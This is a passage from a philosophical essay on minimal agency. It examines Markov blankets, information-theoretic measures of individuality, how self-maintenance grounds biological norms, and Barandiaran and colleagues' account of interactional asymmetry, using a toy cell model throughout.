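The neuroscientist Karl Friston has argued that living systems have a boundary called a Markov blanket. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. In a cell, the blanket would correspond roughly to the membrane.

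A gas in a container could have a Markov blanket without being an individual, as long as everything outside affects the gas only through the container's wall. In *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022), Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer object that people who combine Friston's theory with enactive ideas confuse Markov blankets with the processes by which organisms distinguish themselves from their surroundings. The gas example supports them, because the statistical condition for a blanket holds or fails regardless of what produced the blanket. They also object that Friston's theory assumes a steady statistical pattern, whereas an organism's history can change which variables and constraints matter to it.

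David Krakauer and colleagues take a different approach in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020). They look for collections of things that carry information about themselves from the past into the future. Let *S* be the present state of a system, *E* the present state of its environment and *S′* the system's next state. The mutual information between two quantities, written *I*, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then:

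I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)

The left side is the total information that the present state of the system and its environment gives about the system's next state. The first term on the right is the information from the system's own state, and the second is what the environment adds. A large first term indicates an individual that largely determines its own next state, while a large second term indicates one driven by its environment. Krakauer and colleagues also define a measure for colony-like individuals. These measures don't require a membrane or a sharp boundary, so they could help biologists find units of evolution they would otherwise overlook.

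As an account of what agents need, a score based on how well a system's present state predicts its future has the same weakness as Markov blankets. The positions and velocities of the planets today predict those of tomorrow almost perfectly, so a planetary system would score very high even though only gravity and momentum maintain its pattern. We can use both approaches to identify a system as distinct or persistent, but the individuality condition requires the system to do something to make itself so.

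### Whether the observer returns with the variables

Both statistical approaches require someone to choose the variables before calculating anything. A glass wall may separate a gas from its surroundings in a model that leaves out light, but not in one that includes it. One could search for the division between *S* and *E* that scores highest on Krakauer and colleagues' measure, but only among the divisions that the chosen variables allow.

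Accounts based on dependence also require choices. Brown and Vittadello say that every graph of a system's processes "represents a particular perspective", and that a biochemist and an ecologist watching the same bird would draw different graphs. Whether something counts as a constraint also depends on the timescale. Blood vessels constrain the flow of blood over minutes, but over months the vessels themselves change.

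Brown and Vittadello point out, though, that each arrow in a graph is a claim that someone could investigate. An observer chooses which processes to include, but not whether stopping *b* makes *c* stop. Dependence has an advantage over correlation because an experimenter can test for dependence by intervening in the system.

The problem partly remains, because a coarser description can make a loop disappear. Someone who treats *a* and *b* as a single process will no longer see that they sustain each other. Brown and Vittadello therefore allow only loop-preserving translations between models. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it does not show that every accurate model of a system would contain the same loops. Montévil and Mossio attribute closure relative to "the available description", which later research may improve.

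If biologists extend a cell's boundary because they have discovered a new dependence, they are correcting a mistake, not choosing where the boundary lies. The individuality condition is threatened only if two equally accurate descriptions give different answers even when all the facts are known. This is hard to imagine for a bacterium, because any model detailed enough to explain how it replaces its membrane will include the metabolism that makes the membrane and depends on it. It is much easier to imagine for a candle flame, because one can explain why the flame keeps burning with or without treating the air current as a constraint.

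## How self-maintenance is said to produce norms

Unlike a stone, a cell has to keep making itself and can fail to do so. Threshold theorists base the normativity condition on this fact. They try to derive the cell's own standard of success and failure from what it needs to keep existing.

A standard set by users or designers, such as a household's standard for its thermostat, does not count as the system's own norm. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) observe in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* that the same object can be broken for one purpose and fine for another. In *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, Barandiaran (2025) imagines the European Space Agency using a planet's orbit to direct a spacecraft towards a comet. The orbit could serve that project badly, but the planet would have done nothing wrong.

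### From what a system needs to what it ought to do

The argument that living things have standards of their own runs as follows:

1. A precarious system continues to exist only if certain things happen.
2. So some events help it to continue and others threaten it.
3. So some outcomes are good for it and others are bad for it.
4. So there are things it ought to do, by a standard that no designer gave it.

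The first step follows from the definition of precariousness. A stone also continues to exist only under certain conditions, such as not being ground to dust. But as Barandiaran points out, a stone persists unless outside energy destroys it, while a bacterium needs outside energy to keep going.

The second step is an ordinary causal claim, which a biologist could test by withholding glucose. The third step introduces value, but "good for" need not mean good all things considered. Weedkiller is bad for dandelions, even when a gardener has good reason to use it. On this reading, the third step is fairly easy to defend if a cell's good consists in its continued existence. One could doubt that, since organisms also reproduce, and sometimes die as a result.

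The move from needs to "ought" is the hardest to defend. David Hume argued that no number of statements about how things are can establish how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert answer with an idea they take from Kant, that a thing's norms come from whatever makes it possible, not from how it actually behaves. They illustrate this with the rule against lying. If everybody lied all the time, nobody could communicate, so truthfulness is a condition for communication.

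The Kantian argument is an incomplete answer to Hume. It shows that people must mostly tell the truth if they are to communicate, but not that they ought to communicate. Similarly, a house fire needs oxygen to burn, but it does not follow that it ought to have oxygen. For a cell, the argument establishes only that it must find food if it is to persist. Jonas's view of metabolism helps a little. An organism continually does the things that keep it in existence, so an observer who judges it by whether it persists has not chosen that standard at random. But this still gives nobody, including the cell, a reason to care whether the cell persists.

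A threshold theorist can accept that such norms are conditional. The normativity condition requires only a standard of success and failure that the system's own organisation fixes, and a conditional about what the system must do to continue supplies one. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions speed up so much that waste cannot get out fast enough. The cell's chemistry sets this limit, regardless of anyone's interests, and a cell with different reactions would have a different limit. "Norm" in this literature therefore means something weaker than in ethics, and "ought" means roughly "must, if it is to continue".

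### The model cell

A model with a single variable shows how such a standard can arise. (It is an invented illustration, simpler than the published models.) Let *m* be the cell's store of the molecules it is made of, and *R* the supply of nutrients. The store changes over time according to

dm/dt = R m²/(1 + m²) − m

The first term is production. It rises steeply at first because the molecules in the store help make more of one another, then levels off at *R* because nutrients become the limit. The second term is decay, which is proportional to the amount present.

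The store stays constant when production equals decay. That happens at m = 0, where the cell is dead, and also wherever m² − Rm + 1 = 0, which gives

m = (R ± √(R² − 4)) / 2

With R = 2.5, the two solutions are m = 2 and m = 0.5. A store of 3 shrinks to 2 and a store of 1 grows to 2, so m = 2 is a stable living state. Below m = 0.5, decay outpaces production and the store shrinks toward zero, so the cell cannot recover. If R is below 2, the square root has no real value, so there is no living state and the cell runs down however full its store is.

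Suppose that 2.5 is the richest supply the cell could ever reach. Its condition then falls under one of three headings:

- **Viable:** the store will settle at a living level if the supply stays as it is.
- **Endangered:** the cell will run down at the present supply, but a richer supply could still save it.
- **Doomed:** the store is below 0.5, so even the richest supply would come too late.

Danger also comes in degrees. Time here is measured in average lifetimes of a molecule in the store. If the cell arrives where the supply is only 1.5 with a store of 1.5, it has about 3.8 units of time to reach the richest supply before it is doomed. If it arrives with half that store, it has about 1.2. Once *m* has fallen below 1, the supply the cell needs to recover also rises as its store shrinks. *R* must exceed *m* + 1/*m*, which is 2.05 for a store of 0.8 and about 2.27 for a store of 0.6.

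The number 0.5 follows from the rates of production and decay rather than appearing in the equation as a target. In a real cell, the chemistry would set those rates.

### Adaptivity and the candle flame

The model cell can cease to exist, but it does nothing to prevent this. At a supply of 1.5, it keeps making itself throughout its decline, but more slowly than it decays. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so it does not distinguish a thriving cell from a failing one until the failing one is gone.

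This is why Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, added adaptivity, which requires a system to detect such a decline and counteract it. The model cell would become adaptive with a mechanism that starts it swimming when its store falls below 1.2 and stops it once the store recovers.

There is some evidence that a system can produce itself without being adaptive. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, describes artificial systems with a membrane that produces itself but no network of reactions inside. They regenerate themselves and stay distinct from their surroundings, but show no behaviour directed towards those surroundings. Thompson also cautions that an adaptive system can respond differently to what helps and what harms it without feeling anything pleasant or unpleasant, and he finds no argument showing that such responses require feeling.

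Di Paolo's point is easy to overstate, because better and worse can exist without adaptivity. A model cell in a supply of 1.5 is worse off than one in a supply of 2.5, whether or not it registers the difference. An adaptive system also responds to such differences, and the normativity condition requires this response because it concerns how a system *regulates* its interactions.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard draws a similar line using a candle flame. The flame's heat melts wax, which climbs the wick, where the heat vaporises it so that it can burn. Because the flame helps to produce the conditions it needs, Bickhard calls it "self-maintenant". But it has only one way of maintaining itself, which works only within a fixed range of conditions, and it goes out if it loses heat faster than it can produce it. A bacterium in a sugar gradient, by contrast, changes what it does to suit the conditions.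 Bickhard calls such a system "recursively self-maintenant", because it maintains its own capacity for self-maintenance.

Returning to a stable state is not enough for this. The model cell returns to m = 2 from above and below, and a flame steadies after a flicker, but in both cases the same process continues. The bacterium, by contrast, switches between swimming on and tumbling.

The flame is also a problem for the argument from precariousness to norms. It exists only while certain processes continue, some events help it and others threaten it, and a draught seems bad for it in much the sense that weedkiller is bad for a dandelion. Threshold theorists could reply that nothing is good or bad for a system that cannot regulate itself, but then starvation would not be bad for the model cell until it was given a swimming mechanism, which seems odd. It is simpler to accept that things can be good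 or bad for a flame in a very thin sense, and that agency requires more. Bickhard's account allows for this, since *The interactivist model* (Bickhard, 2009) gives function a thermodynamic basis and treats it as one of the foundational forms of normativity.

### Norms from a history of selection

A better-known account of natural norms is the selected-effects theory, developed by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. It defines a trait's function as whatever past natural selection favoured the trait for doing, and the trait malfunctions when it cannot do that. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Even a heart that has never pumped properly has this function because of its ancestry, so the theory easily explains why it is malfunctioning.

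The organisational account bases a trait's function on what the trait does now rather than on its ancestry. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define a function as a causal relation within a closed, self-maintaining organisation. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps to maintain a body that in turn maintains the heart. Mossio and colleagues argue that this both explains why the heart exists and sets a standard for it. Barandiaran and Egbert describe the result as an inversion of the selected-effects theory, because on this account selection favoured the trait for a function it already had.

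Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium from raw ingredients, identical to a natural one. On the selected-effects theory, nothing in it would have a function, so nothing could malfunction, at least until selection had acted on its descendants. Yet it would starve without food as quickly as its natural twin. Barandiaran raises the same difficulty about new traits, which can benefit an organism before selection has acted on them. This seems a good reason to prefer the organisational account in a theory of agency, because what the bacterium can do, and what happens to it if it fails, do not depend on its ancestors.

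Two other charges in Barandiaran's survey seem weaker. One is that the selected-effects theory is circular, because it must assume that a trait had a function in order to explain why selection favoured it. But Millikan or Neander could say only that the trait had an *effect* that helped its bearers to reproduce, and call that effect a function afterwards. The other charge is that history has no causal role in the present, so a norm based on it cannot explain how an organism works now. The organisational account has a similar problem. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms "virtual", because they consist in what would happen to the system under various conditions, and say that it makes no sense to credit norms with causal effects. They can answer that the organisation from which the norms arise does have effects, but a selected-effects theorist can say the same of the mechanism that selection produced.

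### Reproduction, sacrifice and human goals

Selected-effects theory has the advantage when survival and reproduction conflict. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. Both animals fail by the standard of staying alive, although biologists would say that they are doing what such animals are supposed to do.

One reply is that survival comes first, because an organism has to maintain itself before it can reproduce. Thompson agrees, but adds that when a system does reproduce, reproduction is also part of its organisation. Tibor Gánti's chemoton theory goes further by including reproduction in the minimal organisation of life. Neither version fully justifies a survival norm. Even if reproduction depends on survival, it doesn't follow that survival should take priority when the two conflict. And if reproduction is a norm in its own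 right, then not all of an organism's norms come from its need to persist.

Another reply treats the honeybee's colony as the self-maintaining system. The colony feeds, warms and defends itself, and the sting helps to keep it going. This is plausible for bees, though it means the norm belongs to the colony rather than to the bee. It does not help with the salmon, which has no colony. The most defensible position may be that self-maintenance gives organisms some of their own norms, but not all. The salmon would then qualify as an agent because of the years it spent feeding and avoiding predators, but the norm of its last journey would need a different explanation.

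Human goals, such as winning at chess or carrying out a hunger strike, are harder still to derive from survival. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that norms need not be linked to metabolism, because they can also arise from other self-sustaining psychological or cultural patterns, such as habits that persist only by being exercised. Even when a norm comes from society, they say, it is the individual who internalises it, acts on it and succeeds or fails, and the outcome may affect that person's social identity. A hunger striker might thus be maintaining a political identity even though doing so harms the body.

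The danger is that almost any goal can be redescribed as maintaining some identity. If a woman gives a stranger directions to the station, it is hard to see what would deteriorate if she did not. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the threat to an agent may be indirect, no more than a tension or imbalance that the whole system works to counteract. This covers more cases, but precariousness then explains less. The reply has content only if someone can show, independently of the goal, that some pattern would fade without the action.

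### Actions that backfire

Norms require the possibility of failure, but the full definition of an agent that Barandiaran and colleagues give seems to rule failure out. It requires an agent to modulate its coupling with the environment adaptively, where "adaptive" means that the change "contributes to the maintenance of some of the processes" that make up the system. If a bacterium swims towards a chemical that resembles sugar but has no food value, and starves, its swimming contributed nothing to its maintenance and so, taking the definition literally, was not adaptive. The definition therefore seems to imply that the bacterium did not act at all, rather than that it acted badly.

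One could rewrite the clause so that a change is adaptive if changes of that type usually help. But "usually" needs a reference class. If the class is the bacterium's ancestors, the standard comes from history, as on the selected-effects theory. If it is the other members of the species, the standard is statistical, as in the philosopher Christopher Boorse's account of health, on which a trait is dysfunctional if it is atypical for organisms of that kind. In neither case does the individual's own organisation set the standard.

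Barandiaran and Egbert try to keep the standard within the individual by separating *establishing* a norm from *following* it, a distinction they take from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine. In their view, earlier models had covered only half of this. Either the modeller set the limits of survival by hand and studied how a system stayed within them, or the limits came from a simulated metabolism that had no behaviour. They combined the two. Their simulated protocell contains an amount *A* of chemicals that make more of themselves out of food *F*:

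dA/dt = −(0.45/6) A³ + (1/2) F A² − A

The terms represent the reverse reaction, the production of new *A* from food, and decay. Like the model cell, this protocell has two possible fates. With food at 1.4, it has a living state at *A* = 7.57 and a point of no return at about *A* = 1.76. It has no living state if food is below a threshold just under 1.1. Barandiaran and Egbert call the endangered region "precarious" and the doomed region "terminal". Their protocell can be doomed because food can enter it only at a limited rate, for instance because its membrane has limited permeability.

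They then work out, for every point in the endangered region, the smallest steady increase in food that would bring the protocell back to viability in time. They call these required increases, taken together, the "normative field". A protocell with plenty of *A* in poor surroundings has time, so it needs only a slow increase, while a depleted one needs a fast increase. Behaviour follows the norm if its effect on the protocell's viability correlates positively with this field, meaning it changes the food level in the required direction, even if not by enough.

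They let the protocell move around a flat space with food concentrated at one spot. It swam and tumbled much as real bacteria do, with some random error in its sensing. They show typical runs from three starting distances. In one, the protocell started in danger and twice moved the wrong way, but reached safety and stayed there. In another, it first drifted slightly away from the food, then turned and headed towards it. It was following the norm during that last stretch, but it had turned too late to avoid becoming doomed, and it died.

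A protocell can therefore go wrong by moving against the norm, or follow the norm and fail because it is too slow or the food is too far away. The starving bacterium has gone wrong in that its swimming did not increase its food. This improves on the 2009 wording, because an action no longer has to work to count as good or bad. But the correlation is a property of a course of behaviour, so someone has to decide how long a course to consider. The protocell that twice moved the wrong way was against the norm during those two episodes but followed it over the run as a whole. For a bacterium that met only false sugar all its life, no stretch would be long enough to show it following the norm, though a selected-effects theorist could still say that it was trying to feed.

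Barandiaran later applied the normative field to the parts of organisms. A part is subfunctional if it works in the right direction but too slowly, malfunctional if its effect does not correlate positively with the field, and nonfunctional if it does nothing or has no effect. A heart that pumps too weakly would be subfunctional, an immune system that attacks the body's own tissue would be malfunctional, and a kidney that has stopped filtering would be nonfunctional. He offers this classification in place of Saborido, Moreno and Mossio's account, in which a malfunctioning part satisfies the norms for belonging to the system but violates a further set of regulatory norms. Barandiaran thinks one set of norms is enough and requiring two excludes some standard cases of malfunction.

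The simulated protocell senses food but not the state of its own metabolism, which Barandiaran and Egbert regard as a serious limitation. Since more food is always better in their model, the protocell can follow the norm even though the processes that establish the norm have no influence on how it moves. They ask whether such a system is really an agent, and suggest making its movement depend on *A* as well, as some bacteria's movement depends on their metabolism. They also grant that one could deny that the protocell is an individual, because it consists of a single self-amplifying reaction, or that it is the source of its own activity, because the current state of its environment entirely determines what it does.

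## What makes a system the source of its own activity

Interactional asymmetry is the condition that an agent modulate its coupling with the environment. Whether the simulated protocell is the source of its own activity depends on whether it meets this condition.

A system can be coupled to its environment without acting. When sugar diffuses through a cell's membrane, the cell and the fluid affect each other, and the exchange may benefit the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that the cell has done anything, because its organisation does not drive the diffusion. They tried to define what is missing in terms of energy, then statistics, and settled on a weaker condition than either.

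### Paying for the movement

Perhaps a system acts when it supplies the energy for what happens. Cells link reactions that release energy to reactions that need it, which brings about changes that would not otherwise occur. Kauffman's account and that of Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno both rely on this. This criterion correctly distinguishes a cell that pumps ions from one that bursts as water enters, and a bacterium that swims from one that drifts.

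A gliding bird is harder to classify. The wind carries it, and the bird contributes only slight wing movements, yet it seems to be flying somewhere and not merely being blown there. One could reply that the bird supplies the energy for these movements, and that they cause it to reach its target. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is right, but it uses "cause" in a new sense. The wing movements matter because they direct the flight, even though most of the energy comes from elsewhere.

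### Predicting the change

A researcher might use statistics to locate the source of an interaction, without reference to energy, by recording the states of the system and its environment over time. If changes in the system come before changes in the environment and help to predict them, the system is the source.

Barandiaran and colleagues object that such methods usually assume a stable statistical pattern and only weak non-linearity, conditions that many living systems do not meet. In their counterexample, one person dives from a cliff into the sea and another falls from it. Gravity and air resistance dominate both descents, which differ physically only for a split second at the top. A statistical measure would probably miss this difference, even though only the diver acted.

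The cliff example is weaker than it looks. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that a large sample of nearly identical dives and falls could reveal the difference, and a researcher who knew where to look could compare the leg muscles during that split second. A more basic difficulty is that one event can help predict another without influencing it. A falling barometer comes before a storm and helps predict it, but does not cause it.

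### Modulating the coupling

The third proposal allows the coupling itself to be symmetrical and looks for the asymmetry in who changes its conditions:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p among the conditions Q

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* is the state of the environment. In the first two equations, the left-hand sides are the rates at which these states change, and *F* and *G* are the rules that give those rates. Both rules take *S* and *E* as inputs, so the agent and the environment influence each other and neither has a special role.

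*Q* is the set of conditions under which the agent and its environment interact, including conditions inside either of them. For the diver, *Q* includes the strength of gravity, the build of her legs and the rock under her feet. The parameter *p* is the part of *Q* that the agent changes, Δp is the change, and *H* is the rule that determines the change from the agent's state. The asymmetry is that the environment's state does not appear in the third equation.

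The subscript *T* is the interval during which the third equation holds. Before she jumps, the diver pushes against solid ground. A sequence of muscle movements (changes in *S*) removes the ground from the interaction (Δp), and from then on *F* and *G* describe a falling body. Once she is in the air, no muscle movement can put the ground back under her feet, so the equation holds for the jump but not for the fall. The result also depends on the rest of *Q*, because the same movements a few metres from the edge would produce only a hop.

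Barandiaran and colleagues therefore do not require an agent to modulate its coupling constantly. It must do so systematically and repeatedly, though in an extreme case it may only be able to halt a coupling. The bird meets this requirement because it changes the angle of its wings, even though it otherwise lets the wind carry it.

It also separates the diver from someone who falls because the rock gives way, since that person's muscles did not change the conditions. But if someone trips over his own feet, his movements take him over the edge, so the third equation is true of him too. Barandiaran and colleagues recognise that a proper action is also aimed at an outcome, but they leave this requirement to the normativity condition.

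### A cell that swims and a cell that drifts

The model cell can show what modulation adds. Suppose its nutrient supply is 1.8 where it sits and 2.5 nearby, and a mechanism starts the cell swimming towards the richer water when its store *m* falls to 1.5. For simplicity, swimming uses no resources and the supply stays at 1.8 until the cell arrives.

At a supply of 1.8, the cell's store falls from 2 to 1.5 in about 1.3 units of time. About 8.1 units later it reaches 0.5, and the cell can no longer recover. If the trip takes 3 units, the cell arrives with a store of about 1.04 and recovers to 2, but if it takes 8.7 units, the cell arrives with a store of 0.4 and collapses despite the plentiful supply.

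Here *S* is the store, *p* is the cell's position, which determines the supply, and *T* is the duration of the trip. The cell changes position because its store has fallen. The model has no equation for *E* because it treats the cell as too small to use up the nutrients around it. A cell that arrives too late has also modulated its coupling, though unsuccessfully.

Another cell cannot swim, but a current happens to pick it up when its store reaches 1.5 and carries it along the swimmer's path at the same speed. Its store follows the same curve and recovers to 2, but the cell has not modulated anything. If its store had still been 1.9 at that moment, the current would have carried it anyway, whereas the swimmer would have stayed where it was.

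An observer could not distinguish the two cells using a record of one trip. An experimenter could distinguish them by changing their stores and repeating the trip, because only the swimmer would set off at a different time. Modulation therefore depends partly on what a system would have done in other circumstances.

### Parameters, variables and thermostats

The equations have a weakness that the model cell makes easy to see. Let *x* be the cell's position, and treat it as one more changing variable instead of as a condition:

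dm/dt = F(m, x)

dx/dt = G(m, x)

*G* equals the swimming speed while the store is at or below 1.5 and the richer water is still ahead, and zero otherwise. If we count *x* as part of the environment, we have only two coupled equations. The cell behaves exactly as before, but the asymmetry no longer appears in the equations.

Barandiaran and colleagues anticipate this argument and reply that some constraints are "non-holonomic". A holonomic constraint, such as the fixed distance between a pendulum's bob and its pivot, is one we can write as an equation between positions. The ground under the diver is non-holonomic because it stops her from moving down but not up. They argue that we cannot always turn constraints like this into ordinary variables.

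This does not help with the model cell, whose position is an ordinary variable. Even for the diver, a simulation could track her position and check at each step whether her feet touch the rock. We also cannot define parameters as the things that change slowly, because the diver loses contact with the ground faster than she falls.

Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the distinction between parameters and variables "is often a matter of choice for the modeler", and they would like a principled replacement. One candidate is to compare the complexity of the mechanism that produces the behaviour with that of the coupling, but they think progress will more likely require linking asymmetry to norms.

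Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. Following work by Kenton and colleagues on finding agents in causal models, they argue that whether a system is the source of its own activity always depends on which variables the model contains. They contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, and agree that the wall is not the source of what happens to it. But they also argue that in some cases the model contains an agent under one plausible set of variables and not under another, and they call the choice between the two sets arbitrary.

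"Arbitrary" seems too strong when one model leaves out something that the other includes. In a model without *m*, the swimming cell would set off for no reason, and the model would be worse. Rewriting *p* as *x* is a harder case, because both versions contain the same facts. The swimmer still differs from the drifter after the rewriting, since only the swimmer's position depends on the store. But the store also depends on position, so the rewritten equations give no reason to call the cell the source rather than its surroundings.

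A different problem is that the third equation is also true of a simple thermostat. A metal strip in the thermostat bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which turns on the heater. The shape of the strip is *S*, and whether the heater is connected is *p*. Barandiaran and colleagues can accept that the equation holds here, because the thermostat fails their other conditions. But then interactional asymmetry, as the equations define it, does not explain why a bacterium acts and a thermostat does not.

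### Regulation by the whole system

In a footnote to their 2009 paper, Barandiaran and colleagues add a requirement that a thermostat would not meet. Modulation must be emergent, meaning that it must not be done by a subsystem in charge of regulation, "a kind of central controller". They reason that a subsystem with a fixed norm, unaffected by the state and organisation of the rest of the system, acts on the rest from outside and enforces its own norm, and that only regulation involving the whole system can respond to the norms of the whole.

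The swimming mechanism in the model cell illustrates their worry. It responds to the store, but nothing in the cell can change its trigger point of 1.5. If the cell's molecules started to decay a tenth faster, the cell would have only about 4 units of time after the trigger, instead of 8.1, before it was too late for even the richer water to save it. The cell would do better to leave earlier, but the mechanism would still trigger at 1.5.

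Barandiaran and colleagues think the requirement is probably logically necessary, but their argument does not establish all of it. The argument is an objection to a controller that the rest of the system cannot influence, but not to a specialised regulator that the rest of the system can adjust. One could therefore read the footnote weakly, as excluding only regulators that the rest of the system cannot influence, or strongly, as excluding all specialised regulators.

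Gene circuits pass only on the weak reading. The bacterium *E. coli* has a set of genes for digesting lactose, which it switches on fully when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. This gene circuit is a specialised regulator, but the cell builds its parts, and what the cell has taken in affects whether the circuit switches on. A brain is one of the clearest cases of a specialised regulator, but hunger, hormones and tiredness all change how it regulates behaviour. The strong reading would imply that animals with brains are not agents, so the weak one is much more plausible.

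How much a brain resembles a central controller also depends on how it works. In *Modulation*, Flament Fultot presents modulation as an alternative to the common view that neurons send messages and that behaviour consists in carrying out the nervous system's instructions. If brains mostly adjust processes already under way in the body, they look less like controllers outside the system.

Even the weak reading may exclude some bacteria. A bacterium finds sugar using a specialised sensory and motor subsystem, and Barandiaran and colleagues' clear case of agency is a bacterium whose metabolism influences that subsystem. Without this influence, a fixed circuit might be doing the regulating, and the bacterium might fail the requirement even though it swims towards food just as well.

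Reflexes raise the same difficulty. When a person's hand jerks back from a hot stove, the movement is plainly useful, but the circuit that produces it works largely independently of the rest of the body. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open both the status of such behaviour and how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from the system as a whole.

In 2025, Barandiaran still defended organisational emergence and a kind of causation that does not reduce to causation among the parts. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes up a related idea, which it calls "agent determinism". It prefers this to Dennett's intentional stance because agent determinism tries to explain how an action starts.

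### Measures from information theory

The 2009 paper calls for research into how energetic and statistical measures relate to modulation. Several researchers have tried to quantify how far a system determines what it does. Their measures use mutual information, *I*, and conditional entropy, H(X | Y), which is the uncertainty that remains about *X* once we know *Y*. (This *H* has nothing to do with the rule *H* in the modulation equations.)

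Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure of autonomy in *Autonomy* (2008). They do not use the word in its biological sense, but mean the extent to which a system's present state *S* determines its next state *S′*, once we take account of the environment's history *E*:

I(S′; S | E)

The formula works well if the system cannot influence its environment. If it can, the system causes part of the environment's history, but the formula attributes that part to the environment. For a system with full control over its environment, the recommended calculation leaves the environment out. Most agents have partial control.

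In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer and colleagues compare two measures of how well a system's present state predicts its next one. One leaves out the environment, and the other counts only what the system's state adds once the environment is known. Imagine an animal whose internal clock has two states, day and night, and always matches the light outside. The clock's present state predicts its next one perfectly, so the first measure gives 1 bit. But the light predicts the clock's next state equally well, so the second gives 0. These observations fit both a clock that runs by itself and one that the light drives. An experimenter would have to keep the animal in the dark to find out which it is.

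The two versions can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose a system's next state is 1 when its present state differs from the environment's, and 0 when they match. If the two present states are independent coin flips, the system's state alone gives no information about its next state, but the two states together determine it. The version without the environment therefore gives 0 bits, and the conditional version gives 1 bit.

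Bertschinger (2009), in *Autonomy*, reports a close relationship between this kind of autonomy and memory, which suggests that the measure does not isolate action. For example, an undisturbed clock scores highly because its next reading can be predicted from its present one but not from its surroundings, at least if the recorded history of those surroundings does not include someone setting the clock.

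In a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules, the rules determine everything that happens, so it is hard to see how a pattern on the grid could *make* anything happen. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, address this problem by comparing possible histories. A pattern acts at a given moment if another pattern could have occupied the same squares, in exactly the same surroundings, and differed from it at the next step, either in the states of its squares or in which squares it occupied. Which of the two would happen could not have been predicted from the surroundings.

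For an agent with internal state *M* in an environment *E*, Biehl and Polani show that such actions are possible exactly when

H(M′ | E) > 0

where *M′* is the agent's next state. In words, the environment's present state does not settle what the agent's state will be next. With *n* alternative actions, this entropy can be at most log *n*.

Biehl and Polani acknowledge that random events would count as actions under this definition. They hope to exclude these events by restricting which patterns count as entities, or by requiring goal-directedness, which they have not yet formalised. Biehl's thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, proposes that a pattern should count as an entity only if every part of it makes every other part more probable.

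Ay and colleagues' measure handles randomness better. If *E* is just the environment's present state and *S* the system's, then

I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

The first term on the right is Biehl and Polani's quantity, and the second subtracts the uncertainty that remains when we know the system's own state. For a device that flips a fair coin at each step, both terms are 1 bit, so it scores 0. But a warm stone still passes both tests. Two stones in the same air, one at 40 degrees and one at 30, will have different temperatures a minute later, and their present temperatures explain the difference.

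Empowerment measures an agent's outward influence. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) defines it as the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry through the environment to its later sensor readings. A robot that can move in four directions, each reliably leading to a different reading, has 2 bits of empowerment, and a robot with a jammed motor has none. This is close to the 2009 paper's idea of being *capable* of modulation. But the diver and the person about to slip may have equal empowerment at the cliff's edge, since both could jump. Someone must also decide which variables are the actions before the measure can be applied.

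*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) compares the uncertainty that remains about the outcome, given the agent's state and action, with a backward uncertainty on the agent's side. The difference indicates whether predictability is lost mainly in the environment's response or in the agent. This could help diagnose why an agent has little control, but it also requires the agent and its actions to be labelled beforehand.

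*Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (2018) compares how unified an agent is on its own with how unified it is together with its environment. The measure is integrated information, which is how far a whole does more than its parts would separately. In the model, only the region representing the agent has internal feedback with which to regulate itself. Near the model's critical point, where its collective behaviour changes abruptly, the agent alone is more integrated when the connections between the two regions are weak, but the combined system is more integrated when they are stronger. An agent's ability to regulate itself therefore does not guarantee that this measure will distinguish it from its environment.

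In *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents*, Baltieri and Suzuki try to fit self-sustaining systems into a more abstract framework. They observe that mathematicians have modelled evolution successfully but have made much less progress with these systems. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition that would let researchers find the agent almost automatically in a model with unlabelled variables. This is much harder than measuring an agent that someone has already identified.

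A measure closer to modulation itself would be how much information a system's state carries about changes in the conditions of its coupling. Suppose an experimenter gives half of a group of model cells a store of 1.4 and the other half a store of 1.9. If the cells can swim, the experimenter can predict from the store exactly which ones will set off, so the store carries 1 bit of information. It carries none if a current sweeps away half of the cells at random. This measure distinguishes swimmers from drifters without requiring us to decide whether position is a parameter or a variable, but a thermostat tested in equal numbers of warm and cold rooms would also score 1 bit.

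## The joint definition, its rivals and its hard cases

Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition of agency combines modulation with self-maintenance, and they argue that a system with this combination meets all three conditions. A thermostat can match a swimming cell on a measure of modulation, but modulation alone does not satisfy the definition.

### The definition clause by clause

In slightly simplified wording, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if:

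1. S is an open autonomous system in E, which means that
   - S is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down outside the network;
   - E consists of the processes outside S that can affect S and that S affects;
   - S depends on certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend in turn on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively, which means that
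   - S changes some of the constraints that determine C;
   - the change helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

The words "for a particular coupling" make agency relative to an interaction, so a bacterium can be an agent with respect to its swimming but not with respect to the water that seeps through its membrane.

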